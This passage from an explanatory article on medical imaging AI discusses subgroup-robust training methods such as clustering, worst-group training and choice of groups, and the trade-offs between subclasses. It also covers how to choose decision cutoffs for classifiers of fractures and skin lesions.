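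Worst-group training helped on one collection and did slightly worse than ordinary training on the other. Randomly altering the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their contrast, did at least as well and needed no group labels. CLIP, the large general-purpose model, performed close to chance on HAM10000. Further training a pretrained network on the task often improved results without harming the weaker groups.

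Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, tested a close successor to GEORGE on skin images and mammograms. They clustered images by appearance and then trained networks to perform evenly across the clusters. The average AUC for the worst patient group rose from 0.821 with ordinary training to 0.869 when they combined clustering with a method that trains a specialist network for each group and merges what the networks learn. The same method reached 0.851 with recorded age, sex or skin tone instead of clusters, so clustering accounts for less than half of the improvement. With a simpler method that reweights the groups, clustering raised the AUC only to 0.827.

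Both studies measured performance by patient characteristics, so neither shows whether these methods find more small or faint lesions.

Rebalancing training across patient groups can make a network worse if the groups are poorly chosen. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect fluid around the lung on films selected so that pacemakers were associated with the diagnosis. The networks learned to rely on the pacemaker, and accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.66 on test films without this association. Oversampling and worst-group training helped when the groups combined diagnosis and pacemaker. Grouping patients by sex tended to reduce performance, even though the original network's accuracy differed between men and women. Across the study's four datasets, the choice of groups could raise the AUC by more than 0.07 or lower it by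 as much as 0.08.

Training on random groups was also generally harmful, although Sohoni and colleagues had expected it to make little difference. Developers who cannot explain what their clusters represent therefore shouldn't assume that training on them is safe. Alloula and colleagues studied only misleading cues, so their results may not apply to subclasses that are merely rare or faint.

### Gains for one subclass can cost another

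In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), worst-group training on an artificial image task raised the share of minority images classified correctly from almost none to about half, but accuracy on majority images fell.

A small loss on a common subclass can outweigh a larger gain on a rare one. Suppose retraining raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% for subtle fractures but lowers it from 99% to 98% for the rest. Among 1,000 fractures, 60 of them subtle, the retrained network finds three more subtle fractures but misses about nine more of the others. Retraining could still be worthwhile if doctors would catch the nine obvious fractures but not the three subtle ones. Developers should therefore report sensitivity for every subclass before and after retraining, at the same false-alarm rate.

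### When a different cutoff is enough

Retraining is unnecessary if the network already scores the missed cases above nearly all normal images. Developers can check this by measuring sensitivity for the subclass at the highest false-alarm rate the hospital would accept. If that sensitivity is high enough, they can lower the cutoff instead. Lowering the cutoff restored most of the sensitivity the Adelaide network lost at Stanford, but no usable cutoff could catch the two subtle fractures that the network scored lower than a typical unbroken hip.

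A single cutoff cannot suit every subclass if some are much fainter than others. In the bell-curve model, a cutoff that finds 95% of cases with a separation *d* of 4 flags only 0.9% of normal images, but it finds just 36% of cases with *d* = 2. Finding 95% of those fainter cases would mean flagging 36% of normal images. Sohoni and colleagues likewise warn that, for skin lesions, a cutoff chosen from the overall ROC curve would give lower sensitivity than intended for the lesions that need a biopsy.

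A network with separate outputs for subtle and displaced fractures could have a cutoff for each. But finding 95% of the subtle fractures would still cause just as many false alarms, unless the separate output distinguished them better from normal radiographs. A hospital can make those extra alarms more tolerable by using two cutoffs. A score above the higher one would count as a fracture, while a score between the two would prompt a second reading or a scan.
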